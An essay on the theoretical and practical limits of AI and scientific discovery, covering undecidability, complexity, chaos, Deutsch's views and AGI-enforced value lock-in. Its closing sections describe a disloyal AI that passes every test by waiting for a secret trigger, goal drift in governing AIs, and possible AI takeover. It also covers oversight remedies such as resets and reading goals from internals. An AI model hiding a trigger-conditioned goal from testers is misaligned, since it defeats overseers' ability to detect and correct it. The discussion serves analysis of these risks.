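The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*, repeats the standard argument that no algorithm can do this. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. We could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist, however much computing power is available.

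But people and machines can still settle individual cases. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s showed that a program searching for a counterexample to the theorem will never stop. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 showed the same for a program searching for a counterexample to that hypothesis.

Gödel showed that for any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. Stronger axioms may settle those statements but will leave others open. A machine that searches faster will not find a proof that doesn't exist, though it can look for better axioms, as human mathematicians do.

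Undecidable questions also occur in physics. The spectral gap of a material is the energy needed to lift it from its lowest state to the next one. No algorithm can decide, for every possible description of the forces between neighbouring particles, whether the material has a gap. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proof builds the halting problem into the material. The theorem applies to infinitely large materials, whereas every laboratory sample is finite, and physicists can still work out the gap for many particular models. A machine could therefore design a useful new material without solving the general problem.

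### How to overread an undecidability theorem

Faizal and colleagues draw a much larger conclusion, that the universe cannot be a computer simulation. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A complete theory of quantum gravity would be a finite set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic.
2. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements in its language have no proof.
3. These statements correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
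4. So no algorithm captures every physical fact, and a full theory needs "non-algorithmic understanding".
5. A simulation is an algorithm, so it would leave some facts out.

Redden (2025) replies in *Provability vs. Execution* that the argument confuses proving something about a system with running it. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules decide which cells of a grid are on or off at the next step. No algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. But a computer can run the game without answering that question, because it only applies the rules to each cell. To show that our universe can't be simulated, one would need to find a physical process whose next step depends on the answer to an undecidable question, and nobody has.

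Step 3 is also weak. Gödel's theorem yields unprovable statements about numbers, and the paper does not derive one about a black hole. The paper also adds a "truth predicate" to its theory and defines it as beyond the reach of any algorithm. No simulation could include this predicate, but that is because of how it is defined, not because of anything physicists have observed. The paper counts undecidable problems like the spectral gap as support, although the proofs of undecidability concern infinite families of idealised systems.

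Redden shows only that Gödel's theorem leaves open whether the universe is, or could be, a simulation. People who use the theorem to rule out a simulation make the same mistake as those who infer from a theorem about all possible programs or proofs that an AI could never do some particular task.

### Complexity: worst cases and typical cases

Some problems have solutions that a computer could find in principle but not in any reasonable time. To find the shortest round trip through 60 cities by checking every route, a computer would have to compare about $7 \times 10^{79}$ routes. If P and NP are different, no method can find the shortest trip quickly for every set of cities. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 extends this kind of limit to approximate answers for many other problems.

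All these results are about worst cases. Software has found the shortest route through tens of thousands of cities, and proved that none is shorter, by ruling out enormous groups of routes at once. Genewein and colleagues argue that complexity limits in general are about worst cases, and that approximate solutions often work well with a small fraction of the worst-case computation. Chess programs beat every human player without searching every possible game.

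Complexity theory offers limited help to people who need problems that are hard in typical cases. The encryption system RSA relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Nobody has proved that this is hard, and a new method could make it easy. Zhang wonders whether undecidable problems could supply safer codes, but recognises that a problem with no general solution may still be easy in the particular cases a code would use.

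### Chaos and systems without shortcuts

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the first measurement is off by δ, the error after time *t* is about $\delta e^{t/\tau}$, where τ is the Lyapunov time, the time in which errors grow by a factor of about 2.7. A forecast remains useful until the error reaches some tolerance Δ, so it lasts for

$$T=\tau\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Making the measurement a million times more precise adds τ ln(10⁶), or about 14 Lyapunov times, to how far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, that would add about 20 doublings, or 40 days. The real gain would be smaller, because errors in small eddies grow faster.

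So an hour-by-hour weather forecast for a day ten years from now is almost certainly impossible for any machine. Averages are easier to predict, and anyone can tell that July in Madrid will be hotter than January. A machine that can act also needs to predict less. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without a weather forecast, because it keeps measuring the temperature and correcting it.

Even with perfect measurements, prediction can be slow. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no calculation reaches its outcome faster than going through every step. Many patterns in the Game of Life seem to be irreducible. But a small shape in the game called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so we know without simulating it that after four billion steps it will be a billion cells away if nothing gets in its way. Even when a process is irreducible,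 a fast computer may still run through the steps sooner than nature does.

### Machines that predict themselves

A machine asked to answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer be no?" will be wrong whichever answer it gives. The physicist David Wolpert built a general theory from this observation in 2008. He describes an inference device, which could be a computer, a measuring instrument or a person, by its setup, which fixes the question, and the yes-or-no answer it gives. Since the device is part of the universe, its answer is also a fact about the universe. For every device there is at least one such fact that it cannot correctly infer, because it cannot give the opposite of its own answer.

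More surprisingly, he proved that two devices whose setups can be chosen independently can't both infer everything about each other's answers. If they could, the first could be set up to give the same answer as the second, and the second to give the opposite answer to the first, which is impossible. So at most one such device in a universe could infer all the others.

These theorems hold whatever the laws of physics are, but they rule out very little. A second machine can easily predict the first one's answer, and a machine can be right about nearly everything except itself. The theorems also allow probabilistic predictions. In a game where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, each can correctly predict that the other will show heads half the time. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues avoid the paradox in much the same way.

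### Evidence that does not exist

No amount of intelligence can make up for missing evidence. If two hypotheses give the same probability to everything a learner has seen, their relative odds stay where they started, however long the learner thinks. A yes-or-no observation carries at most one bit, so picking out one environment from $2^{1000}$ equally likely ones takes at least 1,000 such observations. Chernov and colleagues note that Solomonoff's bound is about as good as any learner could achieve in such cases.

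Sophocles wrote more than 120 plays, and seven survive complete. A superintelligence could write a hundred convincing substitutes for the lost ones, but it could not tell which lines Sophocles wrote unless some trace of them survives. It might still recover a good deal that people regard as lost, because evidence can turn up in unexpected places. In 2023, researchers used machine learning to read words inside a papyrus scroll that the eruption of Vesuvius had turned to charcoal in the year 79 and that nobody could unroll.

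### How far people are from the limits

Some authors argue that more intelligence soon stops being useful because the world is too unpredictable to reward it. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. He cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists perform badly. Shanteau linked the difference partly to feedback, since a forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. The comparison can't show whether the second group does badly because their subject is unpredictable or because they rarely learn from their mistakes.

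Mathematics gives clearer evidence of how far people are from the limits. In 2026, 95 years after Gödel's theorem, machines began to settle famous problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Those problems were hard for people but not near the limits of logic. In most other fields, no one knows how far people are from the limits. For example, no one has calculated how little data an ideal learner would need to understand a disease.

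The limits do exclude some technologies. No program can find every bug in every other program, since that would solve the halting problem. No compression method can shorten every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones. But most technologies need only one design that works well enough, while the theorems concern methods that work in every case or give exact answers. A cure for a disease does not have to work for every conceivable organism, and an engineer can avoid a material whose behaviour is impossible to predict. Genewein and colleagues' point about curing ageing therefore also applies to simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. Whether these are possible depends on the details of bodies, brains and climates, which people and machines will have to discover. None of these theorems shows whether such discoveries will ever run out.

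## Deutsch's claim that explanation has no end, and the case that discovery runs out

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that there will always be more to explain, and that people could understand any explanation a machine could find, given enough time and memory. The science writer John Horgan argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that the greatest discoveries are already in the past. If Horgan is right, machines that learn faster than people will only reach the end of discovery sooner.

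### Deutsch's argument

Eliason, in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, collects many of the book's central passages. With some help from Deutsch's later writing, the argument runs as follows:

1. Any change to the physical world either breaks a law of nature or is "achievable, given the right knowledge". If something else made a change impossible, that would itself be a regularity of nature, and therefore a law.
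2. This knowledge consists of explanations, which somebody has to guess and then criticise.
3. All thinking is computation, and any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other if it has enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper is a universal computer.
4. People can create new explanations. A mind either has this ability in full or lacks it, so no mind can reach only some explanations. Deutsch calls people "universal explainers".
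5. So machines can exceed people in speed and memory, but not in what they could ever understand.
6. Every solution raises new problems, and even the best theories contain errors. So knowledge can keep growing forever.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applies step 5 to AGI, writing that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can". He adds that technology can equalise their speed and memory.

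The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies in the book that if our brains lack only speed and memory, "we can understand the aspects in question with the help of computers". He regards belief in any other kind of limit as an appeal to the supernatural. He thinks chimpanzees cannot explain anything at all, so they differ from people in kind and not just in degree.

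Step 1 is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a safe's lock has one 200-digit combination. Physics allows the safe to be opened, and anyone with the right knowledge could open it at once, but no machine could find the combination by trying all 10²⁰⁰ possibilities. Deutsch could answer that a drill would also open the safe, and engineers often do find such alternatives. But they don't help when people want the missing knowledge itself, such as the text of a lost manuscript.

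Step 3 is much more solid, but step 5 does not follow from it alone. As Deep Dish's *Book Review* points out, a Game Boy can also run any program in principle, but it does not write poetry. The argument therefore depends nearly entirely on step 4, a conjecture. Deutsch accepts that nobody knows how creativity works, and the review objects that "creativity" can explain away almost any awkward fact. One such fact is that people differ enormously in which explanations they can follow. Deutsch would probably attribute this to interest and upbringing, but he would need evidence for that.

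### Deutsch on current AI

Deutsch does not think present AI systems are explainers. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him whether a future model would count as AGI if it worked out quantum gravity and could explain both its thinking and why it had chosen that problem. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch answered, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", while turning prompts into output is mechanical. He seems to have stayed sceptical, since the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* lists a discussion with him on 30 July 2026 under the title "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence"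 (LLM stands for large language model).

The mathematical results of that autumn are difficult to fit into his theory. His book's test for a true AI is whether the program or its designers created the knowledge in its output. OpenAI's program passes that test with its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which depends on a new idea. Yet people still choose most of the problems, and the best models make mistakes in office work that a careful employee would notice. These systems look a lot like partial explainers, which step 4 rules out. Deutsch could reply that a proof is not an explanation. The Riemann proof, which nobody can read, would support that reply, but the 13-page proof about matrix multiplication would not, because mathematicians soon learned from it and built on it.

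### Explanations that take too long

A universal computer needs unlimited memory and time, which people don't have. Someone who carried out one step of a computation every second, 16 hours a day, would complete about 1.7 billion steps in 80 years, and a laptop does that many in about a second.

Deutsch's answer is that people can use the laptop. But a person who runs a computation does not necessarily understand it. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without learning what the questions mean. For step 5 to hold in practice, the extra speed and memory would have to become part of the person's own thinking, perhaps through implants. The claim that people can understand anything would then mean that they could become beings who understand it, much as a five-year-old who can't yet understand how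 transistors work may grow up to do so.

In practice, a person can't understand an explanation that takes more than a lifetime to read, even if they could in principle. At an hour a page, a mathematician would need 125 working years to read the 250,000-page prose version of the Riemann proof.

Deutsch would probably say that a proof like that is a bad explanation and that somebody will find a better one, as often happens. But logicians have proved that some short theorems have no short proof from a given set of axioms, and no one knows how many of the theorems people care about are among them. People can also divide the work, as engineers do when they build an airliner that no single one of them fully understands. If understanding can belong to a group, a very long explanation is less of a barrier, though each member has to trust the others.

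### Blind spots and cognitive closure

People can at least see that length is an obstacle. A blind spot could go unnoticed, because a mind that can't form an idea may not notice that anything is missing. The chemist John Dalton was in his twenties before he realised that he saw colours differently from most people, which he learned because others described the same flower differently. If everyone had shared his eyesight, he couldn't have found out this way.

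The philosopher Colin McGinn gave this worry a precise form in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if none of the ways in which that mind forms concepts can lead it to grasp the property. He argues that people are closed to whatever it is in the brain that produces consciousness:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains consciousness.
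2. Introspection shows people their experiences, but not their brains.
3. The senses show people brains, but only as objects in space, and nothing about such an object explains why it has experiences.
4. Theories that start from what the senses show introduce only more things of the same kind.
5. So people cannot form the concept that they need.

McGinn does not think the property is miraculous, and another kind of mind might find it obvious. A machine that formed concepts differently could therefore explain consciousness correctly but never make a person understand the explanation. The astrophysicist Joseph Silk (2019) also suspects the origin of consciousness may be the real barrier to knowledge.

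Deutsch would probably answer that step 4 is wrong about how people form theories. He holds that people guess theories and use observation only to choose between them. Nobody has ever seen curved spacetime, yet Einstein thought of it. This is a good reply to McGinn, but it does not show that people can guess every theory. If all thinking is computation, as Deutsch believes, then guessing is too, and Putnam's argument against a perfect predictor also applies to people. They would miss some computable patterns unless they had outside help. Such patterns are contrived, and predicting is not the same as explaining, but the claim that people have no blind spots at all needs more support than Deutsch gives it.

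He would probably add that a blind spot shows up as a problem, such as a contradiction or a failed prediction, and people can then look for the cause. Machines could help by serving as the outside observer that Dalton had. If machines of several different designs easily learned to predict something, but every attempt to explain it to people failed for decades, that would be good evidence of a human blind spot. No such case exists yet, and the Riemann proof is too new to count as one.

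In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, Horgan argues that people evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes. He says that physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works, although most of them cannot make sense of it. Deutsch answers the point about evolution in his 2019 essay. He thinks creativity spread because it let people copy one another's complex skills, which they could not do without guessing what each action was for, and that it produced almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. An ability can therefore reach much further than the use it evolved for. His answer on quantum mechanics is less convincing. He thinks the theory makes perfect sense if every possible outcome happens in some universe, but most physicists do not share this view. The physicist Howard Barnum (2012), in his review *The Beginning of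 Infinity*, finds many of the arguments in Deutsch's book persuasive but says that the book does not do justice to other interpretations of quantum mechanics.

### The end of science and the basic laws

The idea that discovery runs out is much older than Horgan's book. Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, quotes the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange: "we cannot find more than once a system of the world to establish." Horgan argues that scientists already have the basic picture, which includes evolution, DNA, the Big Bang, relativity and quantum mechanics, and that later scientists will fill in details or speculate about questions that no experiment can settle. The decline in research productivity since the 1930s fits this view, though it would also fit an endless supply of ever harder ideas. Smith expects AI to bring a golden age, because it can do things that human researchers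 can't, even in groups.

Deutsch replies that people have announced the end of discovery before. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that most of the grand underlying principles of physics seemed to be firmly in place. Within 11 years physicists had the first quantum theory and special relativity. But one failed forecast does not show that discovery is endless. Explorers kept finding new continents for centuries until none were left.

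Discovery is most likely to run out in the search for basic physical laws. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity fit on a page, together with about 30 measured numbers. The two theories do not explain dark matter, and they conflict in extreme conditions such as the centre of a black hole. A final theory that fixed these faults might also be short, and a fast-learning machine might think of it within years.

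Even then, science would have plenty left to explain. Deutsch argues that explanations of large, complicated things can be just as fundamental as explanations of particles. People would not have learned about natural selection from a complete theory of atoms. So Horgan's end of science, if it comes, would be the end of one kind of discovery, though he could fairly answer that it is the kind he cared about most.

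### Collisions at the Planck energy

Thinking of the final theory is one problem, and testing it is another. Physicists expect gravity and quantum mechanics to become inseparable at about the Planck energy,

$$E_P=\sqrt{\frac{\hbar c^5}{G}}\approx 1.2\times10^{19}\text{ GeV}\approx 2\times10^{9}\text{ joules,}$$

where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, *c* the speed of light and *G* the strength of gravity. That is the energy of about half a tonne of TNT in one pair of particles. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva reaches 13,600 GeV (gigaelectronvolts), roughly 900 trillion times less.

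Designers of conventional straight accelerators plan for at most about 0.1 GeV of added energy per metre. At that rate, a machine that reached the Planck energy would need two arms, each about 6,400 light-years long. Plasma accelerators have added up to about a thousand times as much energy per metre, but only over short distances. If better ideas let engineers keep that up over the machine's full length, each arm would still be about six light-years long, which is more than the distance to the nearest star beyond the Sun.

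The particles would also have to hit each other. If each pair has a target area of one Planck length squared, about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷⁰ square metres, and the beams meet in a spot one nanometre wide, each beam would need about 6 × 10²⁵ particles to produce one collision on average. Together, the two beams would carry as much energy as the Sun emits in ten years.

A superintelligence would presumably look for an easier test. Physicists already hope to find traces of quantum gravity in radiation from the early universe, or to test in the laboratory whether gravity can link the quantum states of two tiny masses. Some theory might also make a surprising prediction at ordinary energies. But if the predictions of several theories differ only near the Planck energy, more thinking will not show which theory is true. Altman's imagined model might then produce an elegant explanation of quantum gravity that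 neither people nor machines could confirm.

### Technological maturity

Nick Bostrom expects useful technology to run out as well. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009) he calls this the technological completion conjecture. His reasoning amounts to this:

1. Physics allows only a limited set of important basic capabilities, such as curing a disease or travelling close to the speed of light.
2. Scientific and technological development does not effectively stop.
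3. No important capability stays out of reach, or goes ignored, however long the effort continues.
4. So civilisation eventually obtains all of them, which is technological maturity.

Step 3 is the uncertain one. Bostrom says it could fail if a possible technology is so difficult that no amount of work ever produces it, or if people never happen to develop it even though they go on developing others. Step 2 could fail if a war or a permanent ban ended research.

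Bostrom and Deutsch both think that people or their successors can generally achieve whatever physics allows, but they disagree about whether the list of things worth achieving has an end. Many measures of performance do have a limit. No message can travel faster than light, for example. The best laboratory solar cells turn a little under half of the light that falls on them into electricity, and theory allows about 87%, so their efficiency cannot double again.

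There are, however, too many possible designs to make them all. A protein that is 100 units long, with 20 possible units at each place, has about 10¹³⁰ versions, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Technological maturity therefore has to mean that a new design would hardly do anything important better than the existing ones, which is a weaker and more believable claim than that every design exists.

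Fast learners could reach the ceiling soon. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, research effort that grew fivefold a year would raise productivity a thousandfold in about 17 years. But total effort would have to grow nearly a trillionfold in that time, and experiments and factories would have to keep up, so 17 years is closer to a lower limit than a forecast. Nobody knows whether a thousandfold rise would reach the ceiling.

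### Mathematics and facts about particular things

Gödel's theorem guarantees that mathematics will not run out, but it doesn't guarantee that interesting mathematics will continue. A list of sums such as 2 + 3 = 5 also never ends, and nobody would call it discovery. So far, solved problems have led quickly to new ones, as the matrix result did for Zhou. Machines would probably speed this up without ever finishing, though people might find the machines' new questions less and less interesting.

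Facts about particular things are finite in any one region at any one moment, but no learner could collect them all. If storing one fact took at least one atom, storing a fact about each of Earth's roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms would require at least another Earth. New facts also keep appearing. About 130 million babies are born every year, nearly all with a genome that has never existed before. How many of these facts a learner can collect depends more on its sensors and spacecraft than on its thinking. Most are dull, but some would matter a great deal, such as whether there is life on another planet.

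### People's place in machine-led science

Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer argue in Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026) that people might still do science for its own sake if machines make most of the discoveries. They imagine aliens landing on Earth who already know everything scientists hope to find out. Scientists would still have plenty to do, because learning what the aliens know might take generations. Kempes and Krakauer think people who expect AI to replace scientists consider only how useful science is and forget that its deeper aim is understanding. Twenty-five Fields medallists made much the same complaint about AI in mathematics.

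They give three examples of activities that survived better machines:

- **Chess.** The program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and more people play chess now than ever before. Grandmasters train with programs, but the moves they play in tournaments are their own.
- **Marathons.** Sebastian Sawe ran the London Marathon in 1 hour, 59 minutes and 30 seconds. A Bugatti could cover the distance in around 12 minutes, and nobody thinks any less of Sawe.
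- **Watches.** In 1969 Seiko introduced a quartz watch that was far more accurate than any mechanical one. Swiss firms recovered by making ever more intricate mechanical watches, some with devices whose only purpose is to show the watchmaker's skill.

Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts the highest human chess rating ever at 2882 and the best programs above 3600. By the rating formula, the best human player in history would score fewer than two points in 100 games against such a program. People still play chess, so they can enjoy an activity in which they will never be the best.

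The comparison with science is weak in several ways. Chess games and marathons are valuable to the people who take part even if the results are useless to everyone else, but governments fund laboratories largely because they want medicines and machines. Hobbyists can do mathematics because it needs little equipment, but they don't build particle colliders. The watch industry is also a less encouraging example than it seems, because about two-thirds of Swiss watchmaking jobs disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Finally, people can run the same marathon every year, but as Lagrange pointed out, the same discovery can't be made anew.

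Science also has no fixed rules. Carter notes in *The Legibility Problem* that even the strongest chess program cannot change how the pieces move, whereas a powerful scientific intelligence could change the concepts people use to describe the world. Chess players can follow a program's moves even when they don't see the reason for them, but scientists might not be able to say what a machine's theory is about. Carter also warns against relying on partnerships between people and machines. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers, but after 2017 a human partner added nothing to the best programs.

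Carter's argument that people cannot use discoveries that nobody can interpret goes a bit too far, as his own example of metformin suggests. Millions of people have taken this diabetes drug although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. Trials can show that a treatment is safe and effective without showing why. But people need more understanding than that to decide which discoveries to pursue, or to notice that a machine has answered the wrong question. Carter wants research groups to build AI systems that explain results to people rather than find new ones. If Deutsch is right, such systems could in principle explain every discovery, given enough time and perhaps some improvements to human memory.

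Ted Chiang imagined this future in a short story that *Nature* published in June 2000. Enhanced "metahumans" do all the original research, and ordinary scientists spend their careers interpreting it. The narrator argues that continuing this work has practical value because people may notice uses that the metahumans overlook. For example, the metahumans might never think of a treatment that let ordinary people gradually catch up, because they don't need it themselves.

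## A constitution enforced by machines: how values could be fixed for millions of years

So far, nobody has controlled a civilisation for long. Rulers die, their heirs want different things, and rebels or invaders bring down even strong states. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that AGI could change this by letting people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They mostly discuss whether this is feasible and say much less about how likely it is.

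The philosopher William MacAskill turns the argument into a scenario in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). After the arrival of AGI, one power dominates the world. It could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government, and it wants its constitution to last forever. It takes four steps:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to pursue its enforcement as a goal.
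2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI might govern directly. Or every military and police robot might follow the constitution, refer unclear cases to the AGI, and stop anyone from building robots that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's internal numbers in many places.
4. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

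MacAskill compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could verify that the other's military and police systems were built to uphold it.

### Narrower odds, not a frozen society

The version on Forethought's website, *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), defines a feature of the world as becoming locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain beforehand, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. These are the probabilities that an extremely well-informed observer would give, someone who had watched millions of civilisations like ours but still couldn't predict the weather years ahead.

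Suppose machines enforce a single clause, which requires an election every four years. Elections are then locked in, even though governments, laws and customs keep changing as much as before. Nobody can tell who will be in office in 10,000 years, but they will almost certainly have been elected.

The range of possible futures can also narrow without any lasting institution. Human extinction counts as lock-in. A contest between the United States and China to dominate the world after AGI might also count, even if the winner's system of government later changed completely, because the odds of different long-run outcomes would still depend on who had won.

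Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation are almost impossible to change. That definition leaves out a ruler who could change course at any time but never will, which MacAskill regards as one of the central cases. The newer definition includes this case, but it does not distinguish a rash decision to make somebody's first idea permanent from the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and would still listen to a good argument.

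### What brought down earlier regimes

| What undid past regimes | Example | What AGI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but Aten. After his death, Egyptians gradually went back to the old gods. | Nearly all of it. Digital officials need not age, and they could follow a dead ruler's instructions. |
| Revolt | In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers joined the crowds they had orders to fire on. | Most of it, if machines do the work of soldiers and police. |
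| Invasion | The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies overthrew it. | Nothing directly. It ends only if one power dominates or defence becomes much easier than attack. |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread. | Nothing, until little remains to invent or the rulers halt research. |
| Natural disasters | Droughts and floods have repeatedly upset the existing order. | Most of it, through better forecasts, stored energy and widely scattered copies. |

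The deaths of rulers may have only a modest effect on how long regimes last. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, if most dictators fall long before old age and the few who die in office leave heirs who change direction. An immortal ruler who relied on a human army could still be overthrown by it. Machines would probably make a larger difference than immortality, because they could let a regime survive without the cooperation of its people.

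MacAskill's 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, compares present society to molten glass that may soon cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls the underlying claim about history, "early plasticity, later rigidity", contentious. One objection is that civilisation has always been in flux, so it is unclear why that should stop. MacAskill answers that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, yet the ball always comes to rest. The ball stops because of friction, so the comparison is only as strong as the case that AGI would remove the causes of change listed in the table. For invasion and new technology, that case needs further assumptions.

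### Ten copies and one shared mistake

The constitution first has to survive as information. The plan is to store a whole mind that can judge new cases, because a text would leave too much open to interpretation. This mind could be either a newly designed AGI or a detailed digital copy of a human brain.

Computers can protect such a file extremely well by storing several copies of each bit, comparing them regularly and restoring any that disagree with the majority. In ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 of every 100 billion bits typically flip each day. At that rate, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) kept for a billion years with daily repairs would end up with about two million errors if the computer stored three copies of each bit. With five copies, the chance of even one error would be about 1 in 10,000, because three copies of the same bit would have to flip on the same day.

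Fire, theft or an earthquake can also destroy a whole copy at once, so the copies should be far apart. Suppose there are ten, each with a 1% chance of loss in any year, and that somebody replaces the missing ones every year. If the losses are independent, the chance that all ten disappear in the same year is

$$0.01^{10}=10^{-20}$$

Over a trillion years, that adds up to one chance in 100 million.

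This figure is far too optimistic, because losses are never completely independent. Suppose that in one year in a thousand, perhaps because of a war, each copy has a 50% chance of being lost. The average yearly risk to a single copy rises only from 1% to 1.05%. But the chance of losing all ten in such a year is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so the overall risk rises to about one in a million a year, which is 100 trillion times the first estimate.

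Some events could destroy every copy at once. If such an event has a yearly probability *c*, and *n* copies each have an independent risk *p*, the yearly chance of total loss is

$$c+(1-c)\,p^{\,n}$$

Adding copies shrinks only the second term. *AGI and Lock-in* quotes an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. If every such disaster also destroyed every copy, the constitution would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years, however many copies there were.

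The real risk from nature should be lower than that. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing plants, and machines with nuclear power or enough stored energy would not need plants. Human diseases would not infect them either.

Dangers from people or software are harder to bound. A faulty update could spread to all ten sites during the yearly repair, or an insider could order the deletion of every copy. *AGI and Lock-in* names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty, since a highly centralised world might be vulnerable to a single attack that a divided one would survive. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the combined risk from all causes that could destroy every copy at once must be below about one in ten million a year. No track record could confirm that in advance, because even 5,000 years without a failure can't rule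 out a risk of one in 5,000 a year.

The extra storage is an easier problem. Keeping five versions of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 times the space. Finnveden thinks this would be a serious handicap for all of a civilisation's data, but a small burden for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers.

### Will the machines keep their goal?

A perfectly preserved constitution is useless to its founders if the machines do not pursue it, and nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI system a chosen goal. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that a dominant power would face an easier version of this problem than AI companies do. It would need only human-level AI, and it could use slow, expensive safety methods because it could stop competitors from running AI with fewer precautions. Its machines could also misjudge borderline cases as long as they caught serious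 violations. The argument is convincing for a power that already dominates the world, but the power would have to reach that position first, perhaps in a race that left little time for such care. If alignment failed along the way, AI takeover would be a more likely result than a return to ordinary politics.

A system that begins with the right goal may not keep it. Error correction reverses accidental changes to stored numbers, but not the changes made by learning, and a system that governs for centuries has to learn. If its goals are mixed in with the rest of its knowledge, as people's seem to be, new experiences may shift them. Goals also depend on concepts, so a machine that must "protect every citizen" will act differently if its idea of a citizen changes.

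*AGI and Lock-in* proposes keeping power away from systems that have learned a great deal. An institution could frequently reset most of its machines to a tested state. For work that takes long study, such as engineering, copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new design. The paper raises, but does not resolve, the problem that this treatment might be a moral catastrophe if the machines can suffer.

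A disloyal system could pass every test by behaving perfectly until it received a signal that the testers could not produce, such as the two prime factors of a number too large for them to factor. The system could check the factors with one multiplication. To detect such a system, supervisors would have to read its goals from its internal computations, or watch it especially closely whenever something unprecedented happened. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could make its AI systems transparent enough for this.

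### A stored text does not interpret itself

Reloading the original AGI might not reliably settle how the constitution applies to a new case, because the ruling could depend on how the case is explained. Suppose the constitution gives every citizen one vote, and 5,000 years later a citizen makes a million digital copies of herself. The original AGI has never met such a case, so somebody has to explain it before the AGI can decide whether the copies get a million votes or share one. A briefing that starts with the copies' hopes and fears might lead it to grant a million votes, while one that starts with the danger of buying elections might lead it to grant only one.

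The paper's remedy is to load many fresh copies of the original, present the facts to them in different orders and let them discuss the case. This works well against random error. If each of 11 copies independently gets a case wrong one time in ten, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000.

But copies of one mind are not independent. Imagine a civilisation that has fixed the goal of making as much happiness as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new design for happy minds is twice as efficient. The argument is mistaken, but it exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's machines share, so every reviewer approves the design. The civilisation spends the next million years making something other than happiness, even though no file has changed.

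A cautious institution could forbid its machines to think about anything that might change their values. Most would do narrow jobs, a few would work on engineering, and none would work on philosophy. In the extreme case, the institution could also halt all technological progress so that no new dilemmas arose. This might well work for a few million years. But new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to treat a citizen with a million copies, so a ban on philosophy could be hard to enforce without banning much else. And a civilisation that halted its technology too early would be unable to leave Earth before the ageing Sun made it uninhabitable.

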